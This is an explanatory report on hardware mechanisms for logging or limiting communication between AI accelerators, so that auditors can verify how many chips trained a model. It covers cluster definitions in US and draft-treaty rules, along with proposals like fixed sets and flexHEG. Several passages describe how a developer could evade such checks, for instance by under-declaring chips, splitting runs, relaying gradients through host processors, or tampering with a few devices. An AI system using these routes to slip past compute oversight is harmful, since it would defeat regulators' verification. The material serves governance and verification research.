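# Logging chip-to-chip communication to infer the membership and size of AI clusters

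## What is an AI cluster, and why would an auditor need to know its members?

An AI cluster is a group of specialised processors that exchange data over fast networks while working on one task, such as training a large language model. One idea in AI governance is to have those processors, or the network equipment beside them, keep a trustworthy record of the exchanges. An auditor could then use the records to work out which processors formed a cluster and how many there were. The number matters because some rules and draft treaties on AI depend on how much computing a developer puts into a model, and outsiders can do little to check the developer's own count.

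### Chips, servers and the two networks

The processors are accelerators, or AI chips, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A typical server holds eight accelerators and one or two ordinary processors, and a rack holds several servers.

Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network joins those inside one server or, in newer designs, one rack. NVIDIA's version is called NVLink, and in the GB200 NVL72 system it connects 72 GPUs in one rack. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins servers and racks through switches, and each server connects to it through network interface cards (NICs). On NVIDIA's older H100, the chip that policy documents tend to use as a standard unit, NVLink can send about 3,600 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), while the usual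 NIC for each chip sends 400 Gbit/s.

Frontier developers build clusters much larger than a single rack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what such a developer uses, and NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes sites where tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs run as a single unit.

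### Why training needs the networks

A single accelerator has too little memory and is too slow to train a large language model. If a model has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods also store other values for each weight, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, so the model needs at least 14 H100s to fit in memory during training. A training run of 10^25 operations would take one H100 about 800 years at 40% of its peak rate, which is a plausible rate for large runs.

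Developers therefore divide the work among chips. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient for each weight (the direction and size of the change to make) and then updates the weights. Developers commonly divide a step in one of four ways, and each produces a different kind of traffic between chips.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different parts of the batch. Before each weight update, the copies must average their gradients to stay identical. This averaging is a collective operation, a data exchange among a whole group of accelerators. It happens once per step, typically every few seconds or tens of seconds. The gradients for the 70-billion-weight model total 140 gigabytes, and under the usual method each copy's chips together send just under twice that amount per step.

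Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips have to add their partial results together before the next computation can start. The standard scheme needs four collective operations per layer for each piece of the batch, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a piece containing 8,192 tokens (fragments of text) requires 320 exchanges of about 134 megabytes each. Chips are idle while they wait for these exchanges, so developers almost always keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

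A third method, pipeline parallelism, gives each chip or group of chips (a stage) a run of consecutive layers. Only neighbouring stages exchange data. For each piece of the batch, a stage passes its results forward to the next stage, and gradients come back. In the same example, that is another 134 megabytes in each direction, small enough for the slower network. Only some of the chips handle the input text, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem for verifying the training data.

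Some models have layers that contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips. At every such layer, the chips send tokens to the right experts and collect the results, and they do the same with gradients in the backward pass of training. A chip may exchange data with many others within a few milliseconds, in amounts that depend on the text.

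Large runs combine these methods. Suppose 1,024 chips train one model, with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server, four pipeline stages, and 32 copies of that arrangement. If the gradients are averaged in a ring, a chip in a middle stage has 11 peers (accelerators with which it exchanges data) among the other 1,023 chips: seven in its own server, two in neighbouring pipeline stages, and two in other copies. No single chip's record would show the size of the run, so an auditor would have to combine records from many chips.

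### What a developer could leave out

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an audit between a prover, who develops the model and claims to follow the rules, and a verifier, such as a regulator or another government, who checks that claim. Shavit assumes the prover would break a rule only if it could still appear compliant. Such a prover would report some of its activity and conceal the rest, rather than refuse to report. O'Gara and colleagues give this risk of selective reporting as the reason auditors need to know which devices a cluster included.

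A developer could easily avoid a compute threshold by misreporting its cluster. Suppose a rule covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). A developer that runs 30,000 H100s for 98 days at 40% of their peak rate just exceeds the threshold. It could declare only 20,000 of the chips, which lowers the reported total to 6.7 × 10^25. Or it could declare all 30,000 but describe the work as four separate runs of 7,500 chips, each with about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

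Usage meters on the chips would not reveal whether the developer trained one model or four, because every chip was busy for 98 days either way. If the developer used data parallelism, with each group of 7,500 chips holding one or more copies of the model, almost all the traffic inside a group would also look the same. The difference is that in a single run, the groups would average their gradients with each other once per step. An auditor who cannot establish whether that exchange took place has to rely on the developer's word.

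An auditor doesn't need to sort a developer's chips into groups if all of them together could not have reached 10^26 operations, because then no single model did. This test doesn't work for the largest developers, who have the capacity for several such models at once, and it requires a complete list of chips. In the scheme described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier checks that declared uses of computing are what the developer claims, and separately checks that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or at hidden sites. Shavit would track chips through the supply chain so that an owner cannot understate its total.

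Communication records can reveal only some of the chips that a developer omits from its list. If a declared chip exchanged data with an undeclared one, the declared chip's record would contain an entry for a device that isn't on the list. A group of hidden chips that never exchanged data with a declared chip would not produce such an entry. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a variant of the four-runs example, in which a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. The developer would then need to tamper with only those few devices, rather than with thousands.

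### Four meanings of "cluster"

People use the word "cluster" for several different sets of chips, so honest counts of a cluster's size can differ. For example, a hall might hold six servers, A to F, with eight accelerators each, all joined by cables and switches. The operator has given A to E the cryptographic keys they need to exchange data, and is keeping F for another customer. On Monday, A, B, C and E train a model together while a technician repairs D. On Tuesday, D takes over E's share of the run and E stands idle. The run began from a half-trained model that 16 chips in another city had produced a month earlier.

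| Sense | Chips it covers | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wired cluster | Those that the installed cables and switches could connect | 48 |
| Authorised cluster | Those that hold permission or keys to exchange data with one another | 40 |
| Communicating group | Those that did exchange data during a stated period | 32 on Tuesday |
| Contributing set | All those whose work could have influenced a given model, at any time and place | 56 |

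An inspector who walks through the hall with a wiring plan counts 48 chips. The operator's key register lists 40. Traffic records show 32 chips communicating on a single day, but 40 over Monday and Tuesday together, which happens to match the authorised cluster. The set of chips that contributed to the model is larger than the hall's total, because it includes servers A to E and the 16 chips at the other site. The half-trained model could have arrived on a disk, with no traffic between the two sites.

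A threshold on the computing behind one model, like the 10^26 operations above, concerns the contributing set, while chip-to-chip records bear most directly on the communicating group. Even perfect records for one hall and one day can therefore lack some of the information a rule requires, and they lack more when a run spans several data centres.

### The definition in US Executive Order 14110

The US government used the wired sense in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, a cluster had to be reported if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical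 maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Two machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of sufficiently fast links leads from one to the other. For example, if a 400 Gbit/s link joins X to Y and another joins Y to Z, all three machines belong to one cluster, even with no direct link between X and Z. If the link between Y and Z ran at only 50 Gbit/s, it would be too slow to count, and Z would not be in the cluster. In either case, it makes no difference whether X and Z ever exchange any data.

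Under this definition, an auditor can't assume that each cluster corresponds to one job. A cloud company that rents out one well-connected building to a hundred customers has one cluster, even though the building may be running a hundred unrelated jobs. A developer that trains one model across two buildings on separate campuses has two clusters, or none if each building is below the capacity threshold.

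The order's capacity figure of 10^20 operations per second also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips, because the order didn't specify the number format or how to treat "sparse" arithmetic, in which the hardware skips part of the calculation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 takes roughly 101,000 chips. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which lowers the count to about 51,000. Using the manufacturer's figure for sparse arithmetic halves the count again.

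The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the reporting, proposed a revised definition on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It raised the network figure to 300 Gbit/s and excluded sparsity from the capacity figure, which stayed at 10^20. It also dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. Dropping that condition could bring linked sites into one cluster, but the proposed regulation still required "data center networking" (the bureau's introduction to the proposal has only "networking"), and it is unclear whether a long-distance line between two campuses would qualify. The higher speed would have excluded some older installations, but a single 400 Gbit/s NIC exceeds both the old and new figures. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

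President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The proposed rule had cited the order as one of its legal authorities.

### A much lower line in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100s, about 1/6,300 of the US figure.

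The cap on cluster size is low because of MIRI's limits on training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the current draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s at full theoretical speed would need two years to perform that many. A hundred such groups working together would need about a week, so the cap works only if small groups stay separate.

Under MIRI's definition, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The first test covers even chips that no cable joins. A version of the definition in *Article II*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The bandwidth test corresponds to the wired sense of "cluster". MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because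 it is slower than the networks in AI hardware and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The third test depends on what the chips did, so it is close to the communicating group.

It is also the hardest to check, as MIRI has conceded. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that the draft already forbade unregistered training over many small groups of chips, but that an evader could deny that a discovered group was linked to any others. The remedy was a tighter limit on the size of each group, which an inspector can check by counting the chips in one room. The amended definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. For NVIDIA's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but 141 gigabytes of memory, that lowers the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered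 from 16 chips to nine. An evader then needs more groups to do the same work, and each extra group is another chance of discovery. But an inspector who finds nine chips still has no evidence of whether they worked with others.

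## What has been proposed, and has any of it been built?

As far as public sources show, no company sells an accelerator or NIC that keeps a signed record of its peers, and nobody has published a complete design for one. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several related mechanisms, some that would record part of what a chip does and others that would limit which chips it can exchange data with.

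### Logging the weights on each chip

In the scheme Shavit published in 2023, chips log model weights rather than the chips they communicate with. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. For each hash, the developer later has to produce a transcript of the training run that led to those weights, including the data and settings. The verifier then tests whether that training would have produced those weights.

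A verifier needs to inspect only a sample of chips, because the transcript covers the whole run and a single chip can therefore be enough to expose it. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer owns 100,000 chips, and each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average. The developer uses some of them for a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. A verifier who inspected about 60 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching a chip from that run within 30 days.

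Shavit mentions connections between chips only in a footnote. Shavit would like to exempt some chips from logging, for use in education or small-scale research, and suggests restricting their connections so that they couldn't join a large training run. But a verifier would need to confirm later how a data centre had connected them, a problem Shavit leaves outside the paper's scope.

### The fixed set

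Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed such a restriction in a January 2024 working paper, which introduced the "fixed set". The paper was about technical features that might exempt advanced AI chips from US export controls.

In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, whoever sets up the system groups chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in that pod. The chips exchange data at high speed inside the pod, but a strict bandwidth limit applies to all data crossing its boundary. A hardware root of trust, a component on which the other security checks rely, protects the integrity of the connections. The chips also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find one.

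The boundary limit relies on the fact that training sends far more traffic out of a pod than serving users does. Suppose several pods of 128 chips are training the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, each pod holds at least one full copy, and each can send only 1 Gbit/s to the outside. For every weight update, a pod would have to send almost 280 gigabytes to average its gradients with the other pods, which would take about 37 minutes rather than seconds. A model answering users' questions sends out only text, at a few bytes per token.

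Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use a pod of 128 chips as their example. They think such limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus monitoring and physical access to the site, but no access to the developer's code.

### A maximum cluster size

A fixed set is inconvenient for an owner who wants to regroup chips between jobs. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to let the user choose which chips belong to the set. Their broader proposal, flexHEG, would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that can inspect, block or encrypt the data going in and out.

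By default, a flexHEG chip would communicate with other chips only at very low bandwidth. To form a cluster, a user would send a request to a set of chips, which would then verify that they all have the same list of members and that their combined capacity is below a threshold. If so, they could exchange data quickly with one another, but their traffic with everything else would stay slow.

Petrie and colleagues suggest ways to relax the limits. The limit on outside traffic could apply to the average over several days, so that a user could quickly load data at the start of a job and remove results at the end. Backups could leave at full speed if only the same cluster could decrypt them. The secure processor could also lift the limits for a job that a regulator had approved and signed, such as running a model already known to be safe.

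The rule is meant to spare small users from more demanding checks, so its threshold has to be low enough that nobody could feasibly train a dangerous model by combining many exempt clusters. Petrie and colleagues recommend a cautious threshold, because better algorithms will probably reduce the computing needed for a given capability. But they see little point in setting the threshold below the size of cluster that anyone could build from chips without the mechanism.

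### The adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues discuss limits as one part of "verifiable cluster configuration". The other part is visibility: helping an auditor see how many accelerators took part in a run, or letting a developer prove the number. Alongside the fixed set, they describe an adjustable cap, which would work as follows:

1. Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity.
2. Before two chips exchange data, each checks the other's identity.
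3. Each chip enforces a cap on the number of chips it can communicate with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change.
4. The chips check the cap periodically. If the regulator has lowered it, they reduce or shut down their communication with other chips.

A regulator could give a licensed developer a high cap and an unknown buyer a low one on the same hardware. But capping each chip's peers limits cluster size poorly. In the earlier example of a run on 1,024 chips, a chip in a middle stage has only 11 peers. A cap of 15 would not affect that chip, and the developer could add more copies of the model to the ring without giving the chip more peers. Limiting the total number of chips would require either a shared list of members, as in the flexHEG rule, or someone to combine information from all the chips.

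### A register of approved connections

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) comes closest to proposing a record of which devices communicate with each other. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices may send data to which others. In one version of the scheme, the processor beside each accelerator requests permission from an outside governance system to send data to the devices on its list. The system returns an approval certificate and the public keys that the processors need to set up encrypted links. This gives the governance system a map of the cluster before any work begins. In the other version, the processors look up the keys in a local table and don't need outside approval.

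The map shows the authorised cluster, which can differ from the group of devices that actually communicate. A device might have approval to send data to 50 others but use only ten of those connections, and the certificate wouldn't show which ten or how much data it sent. To learn this, an auditor would need peer records, signed entries recording how many bytes two identified devices exchanged in a given period. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to gather this kind of information. A log of memory snapshots could also include network communication patterns, and a device could measure or infer basic patterns automatically. Or developers could declare each data transfer between accelerators, and the hardware would check the declarations. They give more detail on a different log, a count of operations that travels with the data from chip to chip.

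Their discussion of snapshots and audit logs includes two ways to protect a developer's secrets that could also apply to peer records. The developer could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder. Or a regulator could receive them after a set delay, when they would reveal less about the developer's latest methods.

### Recording or blocking

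A chip that enforces a list of permitted peers and a chip that keeps peer records both first have to identify the device at the other end of a link. The first chip then compares that device with its list and allows, slows or refuses the exchange, while the second writes an entry in its records. Most of the technical difficulty is in identifying the device, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure identification of different kinds of devices as an open research question.

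A limit can work without this step only if it applies to all traffic leaving a group, regardless of destination. An inspector could confirm that a pod's only outside connection is one slow cable without knowing where the cable leads, but could not determine from the cable which other pods were taking part in a run.

Peer records handle repairs better than a fixed set of chips does. If 5% of chips failed each year, a developer with 30,000 chips would replace about four a day. In a fixed set, each replacement needs authorisation to join the pod, and O'Gara and colleagues ask whether there is a secure way to grant it. Any procedure for adding a replacement might also let an owner add extra chips. With peer records, the new chip appears in the log from the day it starts work, as server D would on the Tuesday in the earlier example.

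Recording communication also interferes less with legitimate work than limiting it does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar limit and warns that such limits could inadvertently affect other workloads. For example, a limit meant for AI training might also slow a climate simulation on the same kind of chip.

The hardware for a log can also be simpler than the hardware for enforcing a limit. Petrie and Aarne reason that verifying past activity requires only that tampering leaves evidence, so that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A chip that must keep enforcing a limit while in its owner's possession has to disable itself permanently before an attacker can bypass the limit.

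One argument for blocking is that a log has an effect only if someone reads it and acts. By then the developer may have finished the model, and Shavit notes that people can copy a finished model's weights without detection. A log deters a developer who wants to appear compliant, but Petrie and colleagues point out that automatic enforcement would also stop one who doesn't care about later punishment. Blocking would also leave the chip's owner with nothing to report to a regulator, which removes much of the concern about trade secrets.

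Papers disagree about how well a limit would work against low-communication training. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, groups of chips work alone for many steps and synchronise only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that the fixed set directly blocks the communication DiLoCo needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that progress in distributed training may quickly make fixed sets less effective.

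Whether pods could synchronise within the limit depends on the bandwidth allowed. For the 128-chip pods in the example, an exchange at 1 Gbit/s takes 37 minutes, or about 220 training steps of ten seconds each, so pods that synchronised every 500 steps could stay within the limit. At 0.1 Gbit/s, they would have to compress the data to less than a quarter of its size.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also notes that a developer could split a run into smaller tasks, each within the limit, and recommends fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track total computing. Peer records could help because they would include the slow exchanges between pods that a limit allows, though they would not include transfers by disk.

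### What exists today

Operators can already see much of how their own clusters are configured. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA products that provide this information: NCCL, a library that runs collective operations; UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks; and DCGM, which monitors GPUs. These tools serve owners who want accurate information, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on them if an owner wanted to deceive it, because tampering might be cheap. Data centres also use equipment from different suppliers, with different management tools.

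Petrie and Aarne describe efforts by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, to give outsiders a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Both use trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can prove which software they are running. Such a record covers the software and the training process, but it isn't a full log of which chips communicated with each other.

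In August 2024, flexHEG's designers, Petrie and colleagues, reported work on a proof of concept of the hardware. It used off-the-shelf components, cost less than $5,000 per unit, and was not intended to meet all their security requirements. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version retrofitted to existing chips could probably be designed and tested in less than two years.

Building the features into new accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier development. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

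The law gives manufacturers little reason to start logging connections between chips. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, did not require chips to record anything. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for the total computation used to train a model, which can be measured without recording which chips communicated with each other. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location but, as introduced, would not require them to log their connections. Location checks could establish that 10,000 chips are in the same building, but not whether they are training one model or several.

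## Which parts of a cluster can see who is talking to whom?

A peer record has to identify the device at the other end of an exchange, but most components of today's clusters have only part of the information needed. GPUs hold the data being exchanged but often have an address only for the next device on the path. NICs and switches handle longer-distance addresses, which belong to network ports rather than GPUs. Management software can match ports with GPUs, but the operator runs it.

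### A transfer between two servers

Suppose a GPU in server A has to send a 128-megabyte block of gradients to a GPU in server B. The communication library (NCCL, on NVIDIA systems) first sets up the route. Each GPU's process has a number, called its rank, and the processes exchange their NIC addresses over an ordinary network connection. Each NIC then creates a queue pair, its end of a connection for remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets a NIC write into another machine's memory without that machine's main processor handling the data.

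The block then takes this path:

1. The GPU in server A writes the block to a buffer in its own memory. The NCCL code running on the GPU has the rank of the receiving GPU, but the hardware only performs a local write.
2. The NIC reads the buffer over PCIe, the bus that joins the components of a server. From the GPU's side, a device on its own bus has read 128 megabytes, and nothing in the request shows where the data will go.
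3. The NIC cuts the block into about 31,000 packets. Each packet's header contains the network address of the NIC in server B and the number of the queue pair there, but not the identity of the GPU behind them.
4. Each switch on the way reads the destination address and picks an output port. The header also contains the source address, so a switch could record which two NICs exchanged data, even if neither is attached to it.
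5. The NIC in server B uses the queue pair number to find the right connection, checks that the sender may write to that part of memory, and passes the data over PCIe to the GPU. It has the address of the NIC in server A.
6. The GPU in server B receives writes from its local NIC. Only the NCCL code connects them with a rank.

NICs and switches handle the addresses of distant NICs, and a NIC's list of open queue pairs is already close to a list of peers. O'Gara and colleagues write that NICs and switches receive information only about directly connected devices, and that a server's main processor has information about its own interfaces but may lack the layout of the whole cluster. This is a fair description of the cabling, since the number of switches and servers beyond a NIC can't be determined from its own cable, but it is too pessimistic about traffic.

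A larger problem is that a NIC's record can point to the wrong GPU, though still to the right server. Many H100 servers have one NIC per GPU, so an auditor might treat the NIC's address as the GPU's. But NCCL sometimes passes a block of data over NVLink to a second GPU in the same server and sends it from that GPU's NIC, because this can use the network more efficiently.

### A transfer inside a rack

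GPUs connected by NVLink can read and write one another's memory directly. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* describes a rack with 18 compute trays, each holding four GPUs, and nine trays of NVLink switches. Each GPU has 18 links, all of which connect to switches.

Before two trays exchange data, a service called IMEX arranges access to the memory. According to NVIDIA, IMEX sends the mapping information over TCP/IP on an Ethernet network, while the reads and writes use NVLink. The Ethernet traffic is therefore evidence that two trays prepared to share memory, but not of how much data they exchanged.

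Once the mapping is in place, the sending GPU writes the block to an address that its driver has assigned to the other GPU's memory. The hardware translates this into an address that works across the rack and spreads the data over the 18 links. The switches read the address and pass the data to the receiving GPU. The sending GPU's hardware therefore handles an address that belongs to one peer, which it doesn't do in the transfer between servers.

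The switch is even better placed, because each switch chip in this rack connects directly to all 72 GPUs and so has both ends of the exchange on its own ports. But NVIDIA's guide to dividing up GB200 systems (2025) also describes a version with 36 GPUs in each of two racks. Data between those racks crosses a "trunk link" from one switch to another, so a switch port may lead to another switch instead of a GPU.

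### Identifiers, and who can change them

These transfers involve several kinds of identifier. Few of them are permanent.

| Identifier | What it names | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU unique identifier (UID) | One GPU | NVIDIA, at manufacture |
| Cluster UUID | One NVLink domain, such as a rack | Control software that the operator runs |
| Clique ID | One NVLink partition within a domain | The operator's administrator |
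| InfiniBand GUID | One NIC, switch or port | The manufacturer, or an administrator for virtual NICs |
| InfiniBand local address | One port, for now | The subnet manager, which the operator runs |
| Ethernet (MAC) and IP addresses | One network interface | The manufacturer supplies a MAC address, which an administrator can usually change; the operator assigns IP addresses |
| Queue pair number | One end of one connection | The NIC and its driver, for each new connection |
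| NCCL rank | One process's place in one group | The job's own software |

In an InfiniBand network, packets travel between local addresses rather than GUIDs. The subnet manager, a program on a server or switch, scans the network to build a full map of the InfiniBand devices and cables, and reads each device's GUID. It gives each port a local address and loads forwarding tables into the switches. Ethernet clusters that use RDMA have no subnet manager, and their packets carry IP addresses. Cloud customers often see virtual addresses, which the provider's equipment translates into real ones.

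An entry such as "local address 35, queue pair 1,027, 140 gigabytes" is therefore not yet a peer record. An auditor would need to find out which NIC had address 35 at the time, which server contained that NIC, and which GPU was using the queue pair. The first two answers would come from the operator and the third from the job's software. None of these identifiers alone proves that a device is the one it appears to be, because that requires cryptography.

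NVIDIA's driver reports two identifiers that seem to describe a cluster directly, the cluster UUID and the clique ID. According to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*, the cluster UUID corresponds to the NVLink domain, the set of GPUs that share one NVLink network. All the GPUs in an NVL72 rack report the same UUID. The clique ID corresponds to an NVLink partition, a subset of those GPUs that can use NVLink only with one another.

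Neither the cluster UUID nor the clique ID gives the size of a training cluster. A run on 30,000 GPUs in NVL72 racks would involve at least 417 cluster UUIDs, while two customers who each rented half a rack would share one. The clique ID comes closer to identifying an authorised cluster, but only for NVLink. It shows which GPUs are allowed to exchange data, not which ones do, and in the default configuration the whole domain is a single partition. NVIDIA notes that partitioning does not isolate other networks or storage, so GPUs with different clique IDs could still work together, for example by averaging their gradients over InfiniBand.

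Partitions are also easy to change. An administrator can set one up in a few seconds and later add or remove GPUs, while a tenant can only read the result. NVIDIA lets the administrator define a partition by the GPUs' UIDs or by their positions in the rack. If it is defined by position, any GPU moved into a listed slot joins automatically, so an auditor who kept only the list of positions would miss the swap. A newer version of the driver's record, *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v4_t*, also replaces the single clique ID with a list of up to 64 entries.

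### Counting bytes per link and per peer

Current chips count the data they exchange over each link. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 has counters for NVLink and PCIe bandwidth. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, which documents the library for reading a GPU's state, describes separate counters for sending and receiving on each NVLink. On the Rubin generation and later, software can also retrieve samples taken about every 100 milliseconds. NVIDIA intends software to collect these roughly every two seconds, and longer gaps can lose samples.

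If a link connects two GPUs directly, as in some older servers, its counter shows how much data it carried between them. NVML can report whether the device at the other end of a link is a GPU, an IBM processor or a switch, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2021). In an NVL72 rack, that device is always a switch, and the counter doesn't show where the data went next.

For example, four GPUs might share a switch, with each one's counters showing 100 gigabytes sent and 100 gigabytes received. GPUs 1 and 2 may have exchanged data with each other while 3 and 4 did the same, which could mean two separate jobs. But the counters would be identical if all four had formed a ring and worked on one job.

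A switch connecting *n* GPUs gives 2*n* totals, one for what each GPU sends and one for what it receives, but there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible flows from one GPU to another. A rack of 72 GPUs has 144 totals and 5,112 possible flows. Counting traffic separately on each GPU's 18 links adds little information, because each transfer is spread across them. The counters on the switch's ports also add little, because they measure the same links from the other end.

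To count traffic per peer, the hardware would have to sort it by destination or source before adding it up. This would take little storage, because two eight-byte counters for each of a GPU's 71 possible peers in the rack come to about 1.1 kilobytes. NICs are closer to having per-peer counts than GPUs are. Linux can attach counters to individual queue pairs on some NICs, although what they count depends on the NIC model. Two servers may have many queue pairs open between them, so someone would need to add up the totals for each far-end address.

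Ansari also points out that the existing counters were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, and considers them the weakest basis for metering a hostile owner's chips. NVIDIA no longer supports the commands that reset or froze the NVLink counters, which removes one easy way to distort a total. But the software that reads and reports the total still runs on the operator's machine.

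### Reduction inside switches

SHARP, NVIDIA's method for adding up data inside InfiniBand switches, changes which devices are peers. When GPUs average gradients in a ring, each GPU sends partial sums to the next. With SHARP, each server's NIC sends its gradients to a nearby switch, which adds up what arrives from the servers below it and passes the sum to a switch higher up. The top switch sends the total back down. The NIC's peer is then a switch, so a peer record made at the NIC would not name another server.

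SHARP also changes how much data the chips send. In the earlier example with 32 copies of a 70-billion-weight model, the chips that hold one copy send a total of about 271 gigabytes per step in a ring, but about 140 with SHARP. An auditor estimating the number of training steps from the traffic would have to establish which method the run used.

The switch nearest the servers has the information that the NIC lacks, because it has to track which senders' data to include in each sum. A switch higher up receives only sums, and a sum of gradients has the same size whether eight GPUs contributed to it or 800. To list the whole group, an auditor would need records from all the switches nearest the servers, or from the operator's software that sets up the reduction.

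NVLink switches can also add up data inside a rack and copy one GPU's data to several others. If one GPU sends a block that seven others receive, the totals for sent and received data no longer match. A GB200 NVLink domain supports 1,024 groups for such transfers, and NVIDIA lets an administrator reserve some of them for each partition. Pairs of devices would describe these transfers poorly, so a peer record would need a way to refer to a group.

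### Optical switches that rewire a cluster

In Google's TPU v4 clusters, each chip instead has six links to neighbouring chips, forming a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect. There is no packet switch between neighbours, so at any given moment a link identifies the chip at its other end. But chips also forward data for others farther along the grid, so a link's traffic total includes this forwarded data.

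Google builds the grid from blocks of 64 chips. The links between blocks run through optical circuit switches, which use small movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another. Google's control software can move the mirrors to change which blocks are neighbours without recabling. These switches don't read packets, so they can't record addresses or count bytes. They could supply a history of their mirror positions, which an auditor would need to interpret the chips' own records because the chip at the other end of a link can change from one day to the next.

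The mirrors can also make an auditor's work easier. For a job that needs 512 chips, Google can set the mirrors so that eight blocks form a closed grid, with no path over these links to any other chip. The wiring then comes close to showing which chips work together, unless the job spans several grids. Chips in different grids exchange data through their host processors and the ordinary data-centre network.

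### Traffic through the host processor

GPU servers can use a similar route, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a way around restrictions on chip-to-chip links. A GPU passes data over PCIe to the server's main processor, the host, which relays it to other chips. The GPU's own record would show an exchange with its host. Its PCIe counter would rise, but PCIe also carries training data and saved copies of the model. The host could even average the gradients of all eight GPUs before sending the result through any network connection the server has.

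O'Gara and colleagues expect this route through host memory to reduce performance, and suggest that slower PCIe responses could deter its use further. The slowdown would be large for tensor parallelism, which depends on NVLink's speed. It could be much smaller for gradients that the chips average once per step, because an H100's PCIe connection can carry roughly 500 Gbit/s in each direction, more than the usual 400 Gbit/s NIC. Some clusters also send data through host memory for ordinary reasons, such as hardware that doesn't let the NIC read GPU memory directly, so an auditor couldn't treat the route itself as a sign of evasion.

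### Where to keep the record

Management software shows more of the cluster than any other part. One query to UFM can list every GPU in an NVLink domain, and an example response from NVIDIA includes each GPU's identifier, position in the rack and partition. NVIDIA's open-source tool Topograph can discover how servers connect across racks and switches. The job scheduler, which assigns servers to jobs, has a list of the servers each job received.

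But the operator can alter all of this software or its output. That matters less if the operator is a cloud company and the auditor is investigating one of its customers. Ansari lists network layout and bandwidth use among the data that cloud providers already collect for commercial purposes, and judges that monitoring based on this data is currently deployable. Such monitoring covers only one provider at a time, however, and leaves out developers that own their data centres.

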